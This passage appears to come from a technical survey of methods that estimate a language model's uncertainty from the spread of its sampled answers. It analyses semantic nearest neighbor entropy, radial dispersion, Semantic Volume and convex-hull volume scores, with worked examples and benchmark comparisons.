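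$$\hat H=\psi(n)-\psi(k)+\ln c_D+\frac{D}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\varepsilon_i$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the logarithm for large numbers and corrects a bias that plain logarithms would introduce. In *Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances with Application to Entropy Estimation*, Singh and Póczos (2016) describe the result as a density estimate whose smoothing adapts to the data.

The three trains arrive 1, 1.5 and 4 minutes late, so their nearest-neighbor distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 minutes. With $k=1$, the estimate is $1.5+0.69-0.16=2.04$, which is the entropy of a delay spread evenly over 7.7 minutes.

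### Why the estimator fails on answers

One could apply the formula to a language model by embedding ten answers and measuring the distances between their vectors. The first difficulty is the number of dimensions. Singh and Póczos prove that the bias is at most a constant times $(k/n)^{\beta/D}$, where $\beta$, at most 2, measures how smooth the density is. With ten answers, $k=1$, $\beta=2$ and 768 dimensions, this factor is 0.994, and halving it would take $2^{384}$ times as many answers. The relevant dimension is that of the region the data occupy, which may be far below 768, but even with 20 dimensions, halving the factor would take about 10,000 answers.

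The estimator is not especially accurate in low dimensions either. *Estimation of Shannon differential entropy* (Madukaife and Ho, 2024) compared 27 estimators on samples of 10 to 100 points in one to five dimensions. Those based on nearest neighbors generally did worse than the rest, although they are defined in any number of dimensions.

Bias alone might be tolerable, since error detection only needs to rank questions. *Batch norm with entropic regularization turns deterministic autoencoders into generative models* (2020), which uses the estimator to train a neural network, similarly notes that a constant bias does not affect the optimization.

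Repeated answers are a worse problem. If a model answers "1931" twice, the distance between the two embeddings is zero, and $\ln 0$ is minus infinity. One repeat among ten answers therefore gives the same score as ten identical answers. Singh and Póczos rule out such cases by assuming that no single point has positive probability. But a language model gives every string it can produce a positive probability. Its answers therefore have no density in the embedding space, and the quantity the formula estimates does not exist.

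*Sourcerer* (2024), which applies the estimator to samples of 512 points, averages only over the nonzero distances. For answers, this would discard evidence of agreement. If eight of ten answers were identical, the average would include only the other two.

### Semantic nearest neighbor entropy

Nguyen and colleagues replace the logarithm of a distance with a smooth function of similarities. Their semantic nearest neighbor entropy (SNNE) is

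$$\mathrm{SNNE}(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(\frac{f_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the similarity of answers $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ is a scale parameter, or temperature, unrelated to the temperature used for sampling. The similarity can come from an NLI model, embeddings or word overlap; Nguyen and colleagues use ROUGE-L word overlap by default.

The inner expression is a log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. Multiplied by $\tau$, it lies between the largest similarity in row $i$ and that similarity plus $\tau\ln n$. This is meant to let each answer's closest matches dominate its row, as in a nearest-neighbor estimate, without duplicates causing infinite values.

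In the bridge example, each answer has similarity 1 to itself and its twin, and $s$ to the other two answers. All four rows are therefore the same. At $\tau=1$, the near case ($s=0.8$) gives

$$-\ln\left(2e^{1}+2e^{0.8}\right)=-\ln 9.888=-2.291$$

and the far case gives $-\ln(2e+2)=-2.006$. At $\tau=0.1$ the scores are −10.820 and −10.693. The higher number means more uncertainty, so both settings rank the far case as more uncertain, but the numbers themselves are hard to interpret.

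A white-box version, WSNNE, weights the outer average by the answers' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{WSNNE}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar P_i\,\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(\frac{f_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar P_i$ is the length-normalized probability of answer $i$, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. The printed definition builds these weights from log-probabilities, which, taken literally, would give the least likely answers the most weight. This is presumably a slip of notation.

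### The same entropy in ecology

Adding a constant to SNNE turns it into an entropy that ecologists already used. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, consider a community in which species $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the individuals and has similarity $Z_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, to species $j$. They call the quantity

$$(Zp)_i=\sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

the ordinariness of species $i$: the average similarity between a member of that species and a randomly chosen individual. Finding an ordinary individual is unsurprising, and the expected surprise is the entropy

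$$H_Z=-\sum_i p_i\ln(Zp)_i$$

Ricotta and Szeidl introduced this formula in 2006. Leinster and Cobbold interpreted it as surprise and recommended its exponential, which is an effective number of species.

Now treat each sampled answer as a species with a share of $1/n$, and set $Z_{ij}=\exp((f_{ij}-1)/\tau)$. An answer then has similarity 1 to itself, provided that $f_{ii}=1$. Substituting gives

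$$H_Z=-\frac1n\sum_i\ln\left(\frac{e^{-1/\tau}}{n}\sum_j e^{f_{ij}/\tau}\right)=\mathrm{SNNE}+\ln n+\frac1\tau$$

For a fixed number of answers and a fixed $\tau$, the two therefore rank questions identically. Ecologists use the same conversion from distance to similarity, $Z=e^{-ud}$, where here $d=1-f$ and $u=1/\tau$.

| $\tau$ | SNNE: near case | SNNE: far case | $H_Z$: near case | $H_Z$: far case |
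|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −100.693 | −100.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | −10.820 | −10.693 | 0.566 | 0.693 |
| 1 | −2.291 | −2.006 | 0.095 | 0.380 |
| 10 | −1.476 | −1.438 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| 100 | −1.395 | −1.391 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The shifted form has several useful properties that Leinster and Cobbold prove for their whole family of measures. Merging two identical species changes nothing, so any number of identical answers scores zero, whereas the heat kernel keeps their score above zero. Increasing the similarity between two species never increases the diversity. The effective number of species lies between 1 and the actual number.

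It also shows that the scale is compressed at the default $\tau=1$. Since no $Z_{ij}$ is below $e^{-1/\tau}$, the entropy cannot exceed $1/\tau$, so the effective number at the default cannot exceed $e \approx 2.72$, whatever the sample size. Ten completely unrelated answers score 0.84, an effective number of only 2.3. This compression does not harm a ranking, but it makes the default score a poor estimate of the number of meanings.

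Leinster and Cobbold objected to hard species boundaries for much the same reason that critics of semantic entropy object to hard groups. In butterfly counts from the Ecuadorian rainforest, the canopy looked at least as diverse as the understory when every species counted as completely different. But most of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus, and with a similarity of 0.5 between species of the same genus, the understory was more diverse for most settings of the measure. Their method also works for microbes, which have no agreed division into species, because it needs only the similarities between individual samples.

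Their formula suggests another white-box score, $H_Z$ with probability weights in both the outer average and the ordinariness, whereas WSNNE uses them only in the outer average. Suppose three answers give 1931 and one gives 1874, with similarity 0 between the dates, $\tau=1$, and probability weights of 0.3 for each of the three and 0.1 for the other. After the shift, the scores are 0.290 for SNNE, 0.219 for WSNNE and 0.143 for $H_Z$ with both weightings. If $Z$ is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, this $H_Z$ score gives semantic entropy directly, because the ordinariness of each answer is its group's probability. As with semantic density, though, probability weights require removing duplicates first.

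### High and low temperature

When $\tau$ is large, every exponent is small and $e^{f/\tau}\approx1+f/\tau$. The score becomes

$$\mathrm{SNNE}\approx-\ln n-\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}f_{ij}$$

which ranks questions by average similarity, like Lin and colleagues' average dissimilarity and Gruber and Buettner's predictive kernel entropy. The last row of the table confirms it. Multiplying 0.001 and 0.005 by 100 gives 0.1 and 0.5, the average dissimilarities of the near and far cases.

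The approximation is already good at moderate temperatures. Let $A_i$ be the average similarity of answer $i$ to the whole sample. If all the similarities lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded variables, gives

$$A_i\ \le\ \tau\ln\left(\frac1n\sum_j e^{f_{ij}/\tau}\right)\ \le\ A_i+\frac{1}{8\tau}$$

The gap between the log-sum-exp and the plain average is therefore at most 0.125 at $\tau=1$, 0.0125 at $\tau=10$ and 0.00125 at $\tau=100$.

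When $\tau$ is small, only the largest similarities in each row matter. If answers in the same group have similarity exactly 1, and all others have less, an answer in a group of size $m_i$ has a row sum of about $m_ie^{1/\tau}$, and

$$\mathrm{SNNE}\approx-\frac1\tau-\frac1n\sum_i\ln m_i=\mathrm{DSE}-\ln n-\frac1\tau$$

This is discrete semantic entropy plus a constant. At $\tau=0.01$, the near and far cases again have the same score, so the measure is no longer graded.

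Real similarity functions rarely give two differently worded answers a similarity of exactly 1. If no two answers match exactly, each answer's similarity with itself dominates its row sum as $\tau$ shrinks. Every row sum then approaches $e^{1/\tau}$, and the shifted score approaches $\ln n$ whatever the answers are. Ten paraphrases with a pairwise similarity of 0.7 score 1.93 at $\tau=0.1$, against 2.30 for ten unrelated answers. At $\tau=0.01$ both score 2.30, the ceiling that SNNE was meant to remove.

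### How far the name fits

The Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator leaves out each point's distance to itself. SNNE includes the self-match, so every answer's nearest neighbor is the answer itself. At the default $\tau=1$, the nearest neighbor hardly dominates the sum anyway, because an identical answer contributes only 2.7 times as much as an unrelated one. At $\tau=0.1$, it contributes about 22,000 times as much.

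Excluding the self-match and taking $\tau$ towards zero would give a true nearest-neighbor score, the average similarity of each answer to its closest other answer. This would work badly because, unlike the soft sum, it leaves out every answer but the closest. In the far case of the bridge example, every answer has an exact duplicate, so the score would be the same as for four identical answers. Ten answers split evenly between two contradictory dates would also score as complete agreement.

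Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the log-sum-exp makes the score less sensitive to outliers than an average. This is true of the rows of answers that agree with each other, where a stray answer barely affects the sum. But the stray answer also has its own row, and the logarithm gives that row more influence. Suppose nine answers are identical and the tenth is unrelated. The tenth answer's row accounts for 50% of the average dissimilarity, but its share of the shifted score is 59% at $\tau=1$ and rises to 71% when the temperature falls to $\tau=0.1$.

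### Recovering discrete semantic entropy exactly

Nguyen and colleagues prove that SNNE equals discrete semantic entropy for a particular choice of similarity. For groups $C_1,\dots,C_M$, let

$$f_{ij}=\begin{cases}\tau\ln\frac1n & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same group}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

- Within a group, $\exp(f_{ij}/\tau)=1/n$. Between groups it is 0.
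- The inner sum for an answer in group $C_k$ is therefore $|C_k|/n$.
- The outer average contains $|C_k|$ identical terms for each group, so it equals $-\sum_k\frac{|C_k|}{n}\ln\frac{|C_k|}{n}$, which is discrete semantic entropy. ∎

A second theorem recovers the white-box form of semantic entropy. It sets $f_{ij}=\tau\ln\bar P_j$ for answers in the same group, so the inner sum for an answer in group $C_k$ is the group's probability $P(C_k)$. WSNNE weights each answer's $-\ln P(C_k)$ by that answer's probability, and the total is semantic entropy. This similarity is not symmetric, since it depends only on the probability of the second answer.

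Like the corresponding theorem for kernel language entropy, these results show only what the formula can express in principle. The constructions need a similarity of minus infinity between groups, which no similarity function with values from 0 to 1 can produce. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* therefore does not count SNNE, as used in practice, among the explicit estimators of semantic entropy.

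### Results on questions, summaries and translations

Nguyen and colleagues tested six models on the five question-answering datasets that Nikitin and colleagues used. They followed the sampling design of Farquhar and colleagues and prompted the models for brief answers. An answer counted as correct if its word-level F1 score, which is lowered by both missing and extra words, was at least 50%. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the datasets. "Degree" is the average similarity between answers according to an NLI model, and "word overlap" is a baseline that averages the word overlap between answers.

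| Model | SNNE | WSNNE | Degree | Word overlap | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

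SNNE beat discrete semantic entropy with every model, by 0.025 on average, and the token probabilities in WSNNE added at most 0.01. The gain was largest for Llama 3.1 and Phi-3-mini, which gave longer answers than Llama 2. On SQuAD, the lead over semantic entropy was also largest for questions whose answers formed many groups, as expected if semantic entropy's ceiling is part of the problem. Measured by AUARC, SNNE's lead over discrete semantic entropy ranged from zero with Gemma to 0.03.

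The differences were much larger for one-sentence news summaries and email subject lines, which Nguyen and colleagues tested with Phi-3-mini alone. They measured quality by BERTScore, which compares contextual embeddings of the words in the output and the reference. The PRR was 0.64 for SNNE, 0.58 for word overlap, 0.48 for degree and 0.37 for discrete semantic entropy. For translations into English from German and French, the four PRRs ranged only from 0.70 to 0.75. SNNE was again highest, followed by word overlap, and degree and discrete semantic entropy were within 0.01 of each other. SNNE also beat the other three on both tasks when quality was measured by ROUGE-L, but that test is partly circular because SNNE used ROUGE-L to compare the answers.

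These gains depend on the similarity measure as well as the log-sum-exp. With NLI or embedding similarity in place of ROUGE-L, SNNE's PRR on summaries fell to about 0.57, still well above discrete semantic entropy but no longer above the word-overlap baseline.

On SQuAD with Llama 3.1, sampling more answers improved the AUROC, though at low temperatures the improvement leveled off at around ten answers. A temperature of 1.0 gave better results than 0.5 or 2.0, because answers that are too uniform or too varied provide little information about the model's knowledge.

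*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* independently tested SNNE on full-sentence answers from five models of up to 12 billion parameters. It ranked 11 scores by how often each had a higher AUROC than the others. SNNE with ROUGE-L and $\tau=1$ came sixth. It ranked above both forms of semantic entropy, consistent with earlier results. However, it ranked below Lin and colleagues' continuous count of groups and even an entropy over strings, so its earlier lead over other graded scores did not hold.

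### Why the temperature hardly matters

Nguyen and colleagues varied $\tau$ by a factor of a thousand, with almost no effect on SNNE.

| $\tau$ | Questions, Llama 3.1 (AUROC) | Questions, Phi-3-mini (AUROC) | Summaries, Phi-3-mini (PRR) | Translations, Phi-3-mini (PRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.634 | 0.631 |
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.838 | 0.636 | 0.632 |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.836 | 0.635 | 0.632 |
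| 100 | 0.830 | 0.834 | 0.635 | 0.632 |

The reported uncertainty is about 0.004 for questions, up to 0.005 for summaries and 0.015 for translations, so the best value, $\tau=1$, is barely distinguishable from the others. When $\tau$ is at least 1, the log-sum-exp is close to the average similarity, so raising $\tau$ mostly shrinks the scores without reordering them, which leaves AUROC and PRR almost unchanged.

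At $\tau=0.1$ the score is closer to an entropy over groups of almost identical answers. It usually ranks questions in a similar order to the average dissimilarity, since both scores fall as more answers agree, but there are exceptions. Suppose that ten answers split into groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 for one question, and 4, 4 and 2 for another, with no similarity between groups. The average dissimilarity is 0.60 for the first question and 0.64 for the second, so the second looks more uncertain. At $\tau=0.1$ the shifted scores are 1.23 and 1.05, so the first looks more uncertain. The flat results suggest that such reversals are rare or only weakly related to correctness.

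At $\tau=100$, SNNE with ROUGE-L is almost exactly the average ROUGE-L overlap, so it should produce nearly the same ranking as the word-overlap baseline. But its AUROC was 0.830 with Llama 3.1 and 0.834 with Phi-3-mini, while the baseline scored only 0.79 and 0.75. The choice between a log-sum-exp and a plain average cannot explain gaps this large. The two scores must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the version of ROUGE, the preparation of the text or the questions used. SNNE's lead over the baseline is therefore not evidence that the log-sum-exp is better.

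### Related scores for programs

Nguyen and colleagues did not test answers of several sentences, and they note that code and mathematical expressions would need a similarity function of their own. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares programs by how they behave when they run. It keeps hard groups but also measures the distance $d_{ij}$ between them, and its semantic distance entropy is

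$$\mathrm{SDE}=\sum_{i<j}p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of programs in group $i$. Twice this sum is Rao's quadratic entropy, the expected distance between two randomly chosen members. In Leinster and Cobbold's family, it is the entropy of order 2, which gives less weight to rare species than the order-1 entropy behind SNNE. Lin and colleagues' average dissimilarity is also an entropy of order 2, with each answer as its own group.

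A second version measures only the distance from the group $c^*$ that contains the program the user would actually receive:

$$\mathrm{DSDE}=\sum_{i\ne c^*}p_i\,d_{c^*,i}$$

If three programs behave the same way and a fourth behaves completely differently, at distance 1 from the others, the semantic distance entropy is 0.19 whichever program the user gets, but the second score is 0.25 if the user gets one of the three and 0.75 if the user gets the fourth.

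## Radius, volume and direction: geometric measures of embedding spread

SNNE and related methods compare sampled answers pair by pair. A more direct approach treats the answers' embeddings as a cloud of points and measures the cloud's size. A larger cloud suggests that the model is less certain. Researchers have measured the cloud's radius, its volume and the range of directions in which its points lie.

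We can apply these measures to the bridge example if we treat its assumed similarities as cosines between embeddings of length 1. Each case then has two distinct points, with two answers at each. The cosine between the points is 0.8 in the near case and 0 in the far case.

### Distance from the centroid

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, introduce the Radial Dispersion Score (RDS), which adds up the distances of the answers from their average:

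$$\mathrm{RDS}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert u_i-\bar u\rVert_1,\qquad \bar u=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$, rescaled to length 1, and $\bar u$ is the centroid. The subscript 1 marks the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences across coordinates. Later papers do not always use this norm. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) defines RDS as the mean Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the centroid.

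In the bridge example, every answer lies at the same Euclidean distance from the centroid, $\sqrt{(1-s)/2}$. This is 0.316 in the near case and 0.707 in the far case.

The L1 distance has no single value in the example because it depends on how the embeddings are oriented relative to the coordinate axes. In two dimensions, each answer in the far case is at L1 distance 1 from the centroid if the two points lie on the axes, but a 45-degree rotation reduces this to 0.707 without changing any cosine. The effect is usually smaller with hundreds of coordinates. If the differences are spread fairly evenly over the coordinates, the L1 distance is nearly proportional to the Euclidean distance, so both measures rank questions in almost the same order.

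The L1 norm of a vector is never smaller than its Euclidean norm, so the Euclidean version gives the tighter upper bound on variance. Nguyen, Gupta and Le prefer L1 partly because they believe the opposite. They also expect L1 to respond more strongly to large deviations, but doubling a deviation doubles both distances. Since neither reason supports L1, the case for it depends on its results.

### Squared radius and average cosine

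Squaring the Euclidean distances leads back to a familiar score. For embeddings of length 1,

$$\frac1n\sum_i\lVert u_i-\bar u\rVert^2=1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(u_i,u_j)$$

where the double sum includes each answer's cosine with itself. The proof takes three steps:

- Expanding the square gives $\lVert u_i-\bar u\rVert^2=1-2\,u_i\cdot\bar u+\lVert\bar u\rVert^2$.
- The average of $u_i\cdot\bar u$ over the answers is $\bar u\cdot\bar u=\lVert\bar u\rVert^2$, so the average squared distance is $1-\lVert\bar u\rVert^2$.
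- Since $\bar u$ is the average of the embeddings, $\lVert\bar u\rVert^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}u_i\cdot u_j$, and each product of unit vectors is a cosine. ∎

This gives 0.1 in the near case and 0.5 in the far case, the same values as Lin and colleagues' average dissimilarity. Predictive kernel entropy with a cosine kernel ranks questions in the same order.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le call the mean squared distance EigenEmbed and use it as a baseline. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, also lists EigenEmbed and RDS as separate methods. The two methods differ only in which norm they use and whether they square the distance, so they should usually agree.

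Squaring matters most when one answer is far from the rest. Nine identical answers and one unrelated answer have a mean squared distance from their centroid of 0.18, as do ten answers in which every pair has a cosine of 0.8. The mean Euclidean distance is 0.25 for the first set and 0.42 for the second, so the unsquared score gives less weight to the outlier.

When answers point in opposite directions and cancel out in the centroid, EigenEmbed reaches its maximum of 1. Nguyen, Gupta and Le argue that RDS is more informative in this case, but every answer is then exactly 1 from the centroid, so the Euclidean version of RDS is also at its maximum. The L1 version can still vary, but only with the position of the embeddings relative to the axes. The situation is probably rare, because it requires an average cosine of −0.11 between ten different answers, and answers to the same question tend to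 have similar embeddings.

### How well the radius predicts errors

Nguyen, Gupta and Le tested four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 and measured how well each score predicted whether a separate greedy answer was correct. On the two arithmetic datasets, an answer counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly. On SciQ and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the models.

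| Score | GPQA | SciQ | Arithmetic | SVAMP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Degree | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| EigenEmbed | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| RDS, Euclidean | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| RDS, L1 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| RDS, L1 with probabilities | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

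The last row is a white-box version that weights the answers by their rescaled probabilities, both in the centroid and in the sum of distances. It ranked first in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

The four radius scores are within 0.02 of each other on average, as the identity suggests. Removing the square adds 0.006 and switching to L1 adds another 0.007, but the paper reports no error margins for these averages. A much simpler score, the share of samples that disagree with the most common answer, exactly matched the weighted RDS on SVAMP. On GPQA and SciQ, where the wording varies more, it scored 0.12 and 0.03 lower.

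RDS is a sum, so it grows in proportion to the number of answers, and scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable. Nguyen, Gupta and Le varied the number of answers for one model, Falcon3 7B. Increasing it from 10 to 40 lowered the AUROC of RDS by 0.01 on both GPQA and SVAMP, and lowered the AUROC of degree by 0.01 on GPQA and 0.06 on SVAMP. With five answers, degree had a slightly higher AUROC than RDS on both datasets.

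### Semantic Volume

A radius does not distinguish a cloud that spreads in one direction from one that spreads in many. Volume does. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, put the unit embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute

$$\mathrm{SV}=\ln\det\left(V^\top V+\epsilon I\right)$$

The Gram matrix $V^\top V$ holds the cosines of all pairs, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Without $\epsilon$, the determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box (parallelepiped) whose edges are the embeddings. For two answers at an angle $\theta$, this is $1-\cos^2\theta=\sin^2\theta$, the squared area of a parallelogram. It is 1 for unrelated answers and approaches 0 as they become alike.

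The logarithm connects the volume to entropy. If the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, their differential entropy is

$$H=\tfrac12\ln\det\Sigma+\tfrac d2\left(\ln 2\pi+1\right)$$

The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are the variances along the cloud's main axes. Their product, the determinant, is proportional to the squared volume of an ellipsoid around the cloud. The second term is the same for every question, so ranking questions by $\ln\det\Sigma$ gives the same order as ranking them by entropy.

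Li, Yu and colleagues argue that the Gram determinant gives the same ranking. Their proof requires the sample covariance to be close to its true value, which takes many more answers than dimensions. But $V^\top V$ has determinant zero whenever there are more answers than dimensions, so the result is better seen as motivation than as a guarantee for 20 answers. They also checked the Gaussian assumption by comparing the embeddings' distances from their mean with the distribution expected under it. The fit was good ($R^2$ above 0.8) for 90.5% of the sets of rewritten questions and 71.4% of the sets of answers.

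Researchers have used several versions of the matrix. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) lists the covariance, cosine similarity and Gram matrices, all with an added constant. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) proves that the regularized determinant of the covariance grows as groups of answers move apart, if the spread within each group stays the same.

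### Duplicates and the added constant

Two identical answers give the Gram matrix two identical columns, so its determinant is zero and the determinant's logarithm is minus infinity. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents this, but it then determines most of the score. Each exact duplicate produces a zero eigenvalue, which the constant changes to $\epsilon$, contributing $\ln\epsilon$ to the logarithm. This is −13.8 for $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the value in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, and −23.0 for $\epsilon=10^{-10}$, the value used by Li, Yu and colleagues.

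The Gram matrix of the bridge example has the eigenvalues $2+2s$, $2-2s$, 0 and 0, which give the following scores.

| $\epsilon$ | Four identical answers | Near case | Far case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | −40.06 | −27.27 | −26.24 |
| $10^{-10}$ | −67.69 | −45.69 | −44.67 |

The order is right, but the distance between the two dates changes the score by only 1.02, while one more duplicate changes it by more than ten. Four different wordings of the same correct date, with a cosine of 0.98 between every pair, score −10.36. They therefore score as far more uncertain than an even split between two contradictory dates, the error that semantic entropy was designed to avoid.

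The same effect appears when answers form groups of identical strings with no similarity between the groups. For group sizes $m_1,\dots,m_M$, the score is approximately

$$\mathrm{SV}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{M}\ln m_k+(n-M)\ln\epsilon$$

The second term depends only on the number of groups and usually outweighs the first. Ten answers split into groups of 8, 1 and 1 score higher than ten split into two groups of 5, whereas discrete semantic entropy ranks them in the opposite order, at 0.64 and 0.69 respectively.

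Li, Yu and colleagues consider the constant negligible because it is tiny compared with the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, but it affects the smallest eigenvalues. They also say that exact repetition is rare, but it is common in their own examples of correct answers. Asked which country the Ebro River is in, the model answered "Spain" in all five samples shown, while five samples for a question it got wrong named five different people. On short answers, much of the measure's success may come from counting distinct strings.

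They also use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, to reduce the embeddings to 10 dimensions for questions and 20 for answers. Twenty vectors in 10 dimensions always have at least ten zero eigenvalues, and these ten lower every score by the same 230. Duplicates then have this large effect only if fewer than ten distinct texts remain.

### Ambiguous questions and wrong answers

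Li, Yu and colleagues apply the measure to questions as well as answers. To detect ambiguity, they ask a language model for 20 versions of a question, each with concrete context added, and measure the volume of the versions' embeddings. Versions of "Who plays Harry in The Amazing Spider-Man 2?" barely differed. Versions of "What is the theme of Togetherness?" referred to a television series, a novel and an album. Like the later method of Nahum and colleagues, this way of detecting ambiguity needs no answers.

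On CLAMBER, a benchmark with equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, the method classified 58.0% correctly, compared with 50.2% for semantic entropy on the same rewritten questions and 57.3% for the best ChatGPT prompt. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 69.1%, only slightly above the 66.7% from calling every question ambiguous.

Semantic Volume's results were better for detecting wrong answers. On a balanced set of 5,000 TriviaQA questions, with 20 answers each from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the AUROC was 0.797 for Semantic Volume, 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.733 for average word overlap. On SQuAD, the AUROCs were 0.688, 0.649 and 0.624, respectively. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered the TriviaQA questions, the AUROC for word overlap rose to 0.787 while Semantic Volume's stayed at 0.797, so Semantic Volume had little advantage over a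 method that needs no encoder.

### The volume of an enclosing hull

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, measure the region that the answers occupy, and use the same geometry to choose among them. Their question-level score, Geometric Volume, has four steps:

1. Sample 20 answers at temperature 1.
2. Embed them, rescale the embeddings to length 1 and reduce them to 15 dimensions with PCA.
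3. Find 16 archetypes, which are extreme points near the edge of the cloud.
4. Compute the volume of the convex hull of the archetypes, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

In step 3, each archetype must be a weighted average of the answers. The algorithm chooses the archetypes so that weighted averages of them reproduce the answers as closely as possible. The score is

$$H_G=\frac{1}{m}\ln\left(\mathrm{Vol}+\epsilon\right)$$

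where $m$ is the dimension of the hull and $\epsilon$ is a small constant such as $10^{-12}$. In the bridge example with two archetypes, the hull is a line segment between the two points. Its length is 0.632 in the near case and 1.414 in the far case, so the scores are −0.46 and 0.35.

Phillips and colleagues justify the volume as a bound on entropy. A distribution confined to a region of volume $\mathrm{Vol}$ has a differential entropy of at most $\ln\mathrm{Vol}$, reached only when the distribution is uniform. Real samples can be far from uniform. Nine identical answers and one unrelated answer have the same hull as five copies of each, so a single outlier can determine the score. The bound also assumes that further answers would stay inside a hull estimated from only 20 answers.

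They also prove that the hull is smaller than the corresponding parallelepiped by a factor of $m!$, and conclude that their measure gives a tighter bound than Semantic Volume. But if $m$ is the same for every question, this factor shifts all the log-volumes equally, so it cannot improve a ranking.

The factor makes the volumes extremely small. Sixteen mutually unrelated embeddings span a 15-dimensional hull with a volume of $3\times10^{-12}$, about the size of the added constant. Answers that are more alike have much smaller hulls, so most scores lie close to $\ln(10^{-12})/15=-1.84$. This compression can leave the ranking intact, but a question with fewer than 16 distinct answers has a hull of zero volume and always scores −1.84.

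Measuring each hull in its own dimension would not solve the problem. Ten unrelated answers span a nine-dimensional hull and would score −1.29, far below the 0.35 for a split between two answers.

Phillips and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average AUROC over the four models. The first row is for detecting ambiguous questions, and the other rows are for detecting wrong answers.

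| Dataset | Geometric Volume | Semantic Volume | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAMBER (ambiguity) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| ScienceQA (multiple choice) | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| MedicalQA (exam questions) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| K-QA (questions from patients) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Geometric Volume equaled or beat Semantic Volume in all 20 combinations. It beat semantic entropy in 10 of the 16 combinations that involved wrong answers. The paper's abstract calls its results on medical datasets superior, which is true for K-QA but not for the average AUROC on MedicalQA. Semantic Volume did worse than semantic entropy with every model on TriviaQA, the opposite of what Li, Yu and colleagues report.

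On TriviaQA, reducing the embeddings to 2 dimensions instead of 15 lowered the AUROC of Geometric Volume from 0.753 to 0.692, and sampling 5 answers instead of 20 lowered it to 0.705. Varying the number of archetypes between 4 and 16 made no difference.

### Choosing the least suspicious answer

The answer-level score, Geometric Suspicion, combines three signs that an answer is unusual:

- its average squared distance to its five nearest neighbors;
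- its distance from the centroid;
- its reliance on archetypes that the other answers rarely use.

For each sign, Phillips and colleagues count how many of the $n$ answers are at least as extreme as answer $i$, including answer $i$ itself, and convert the count $c$ into $p=(1+c)/(n+1)$. The answer's suspicion is $-2\sum\ln p$ over the three signs. If three answers are 1931 and one is 1874, every $p$ is 1 for the 1931 answers, so each has a suspicion of 0. Every $p$ is $2/5$ for the 1874 answer, so its suspicion is 5.50. The system then returns the least suspicious answer in place of the model's default one.

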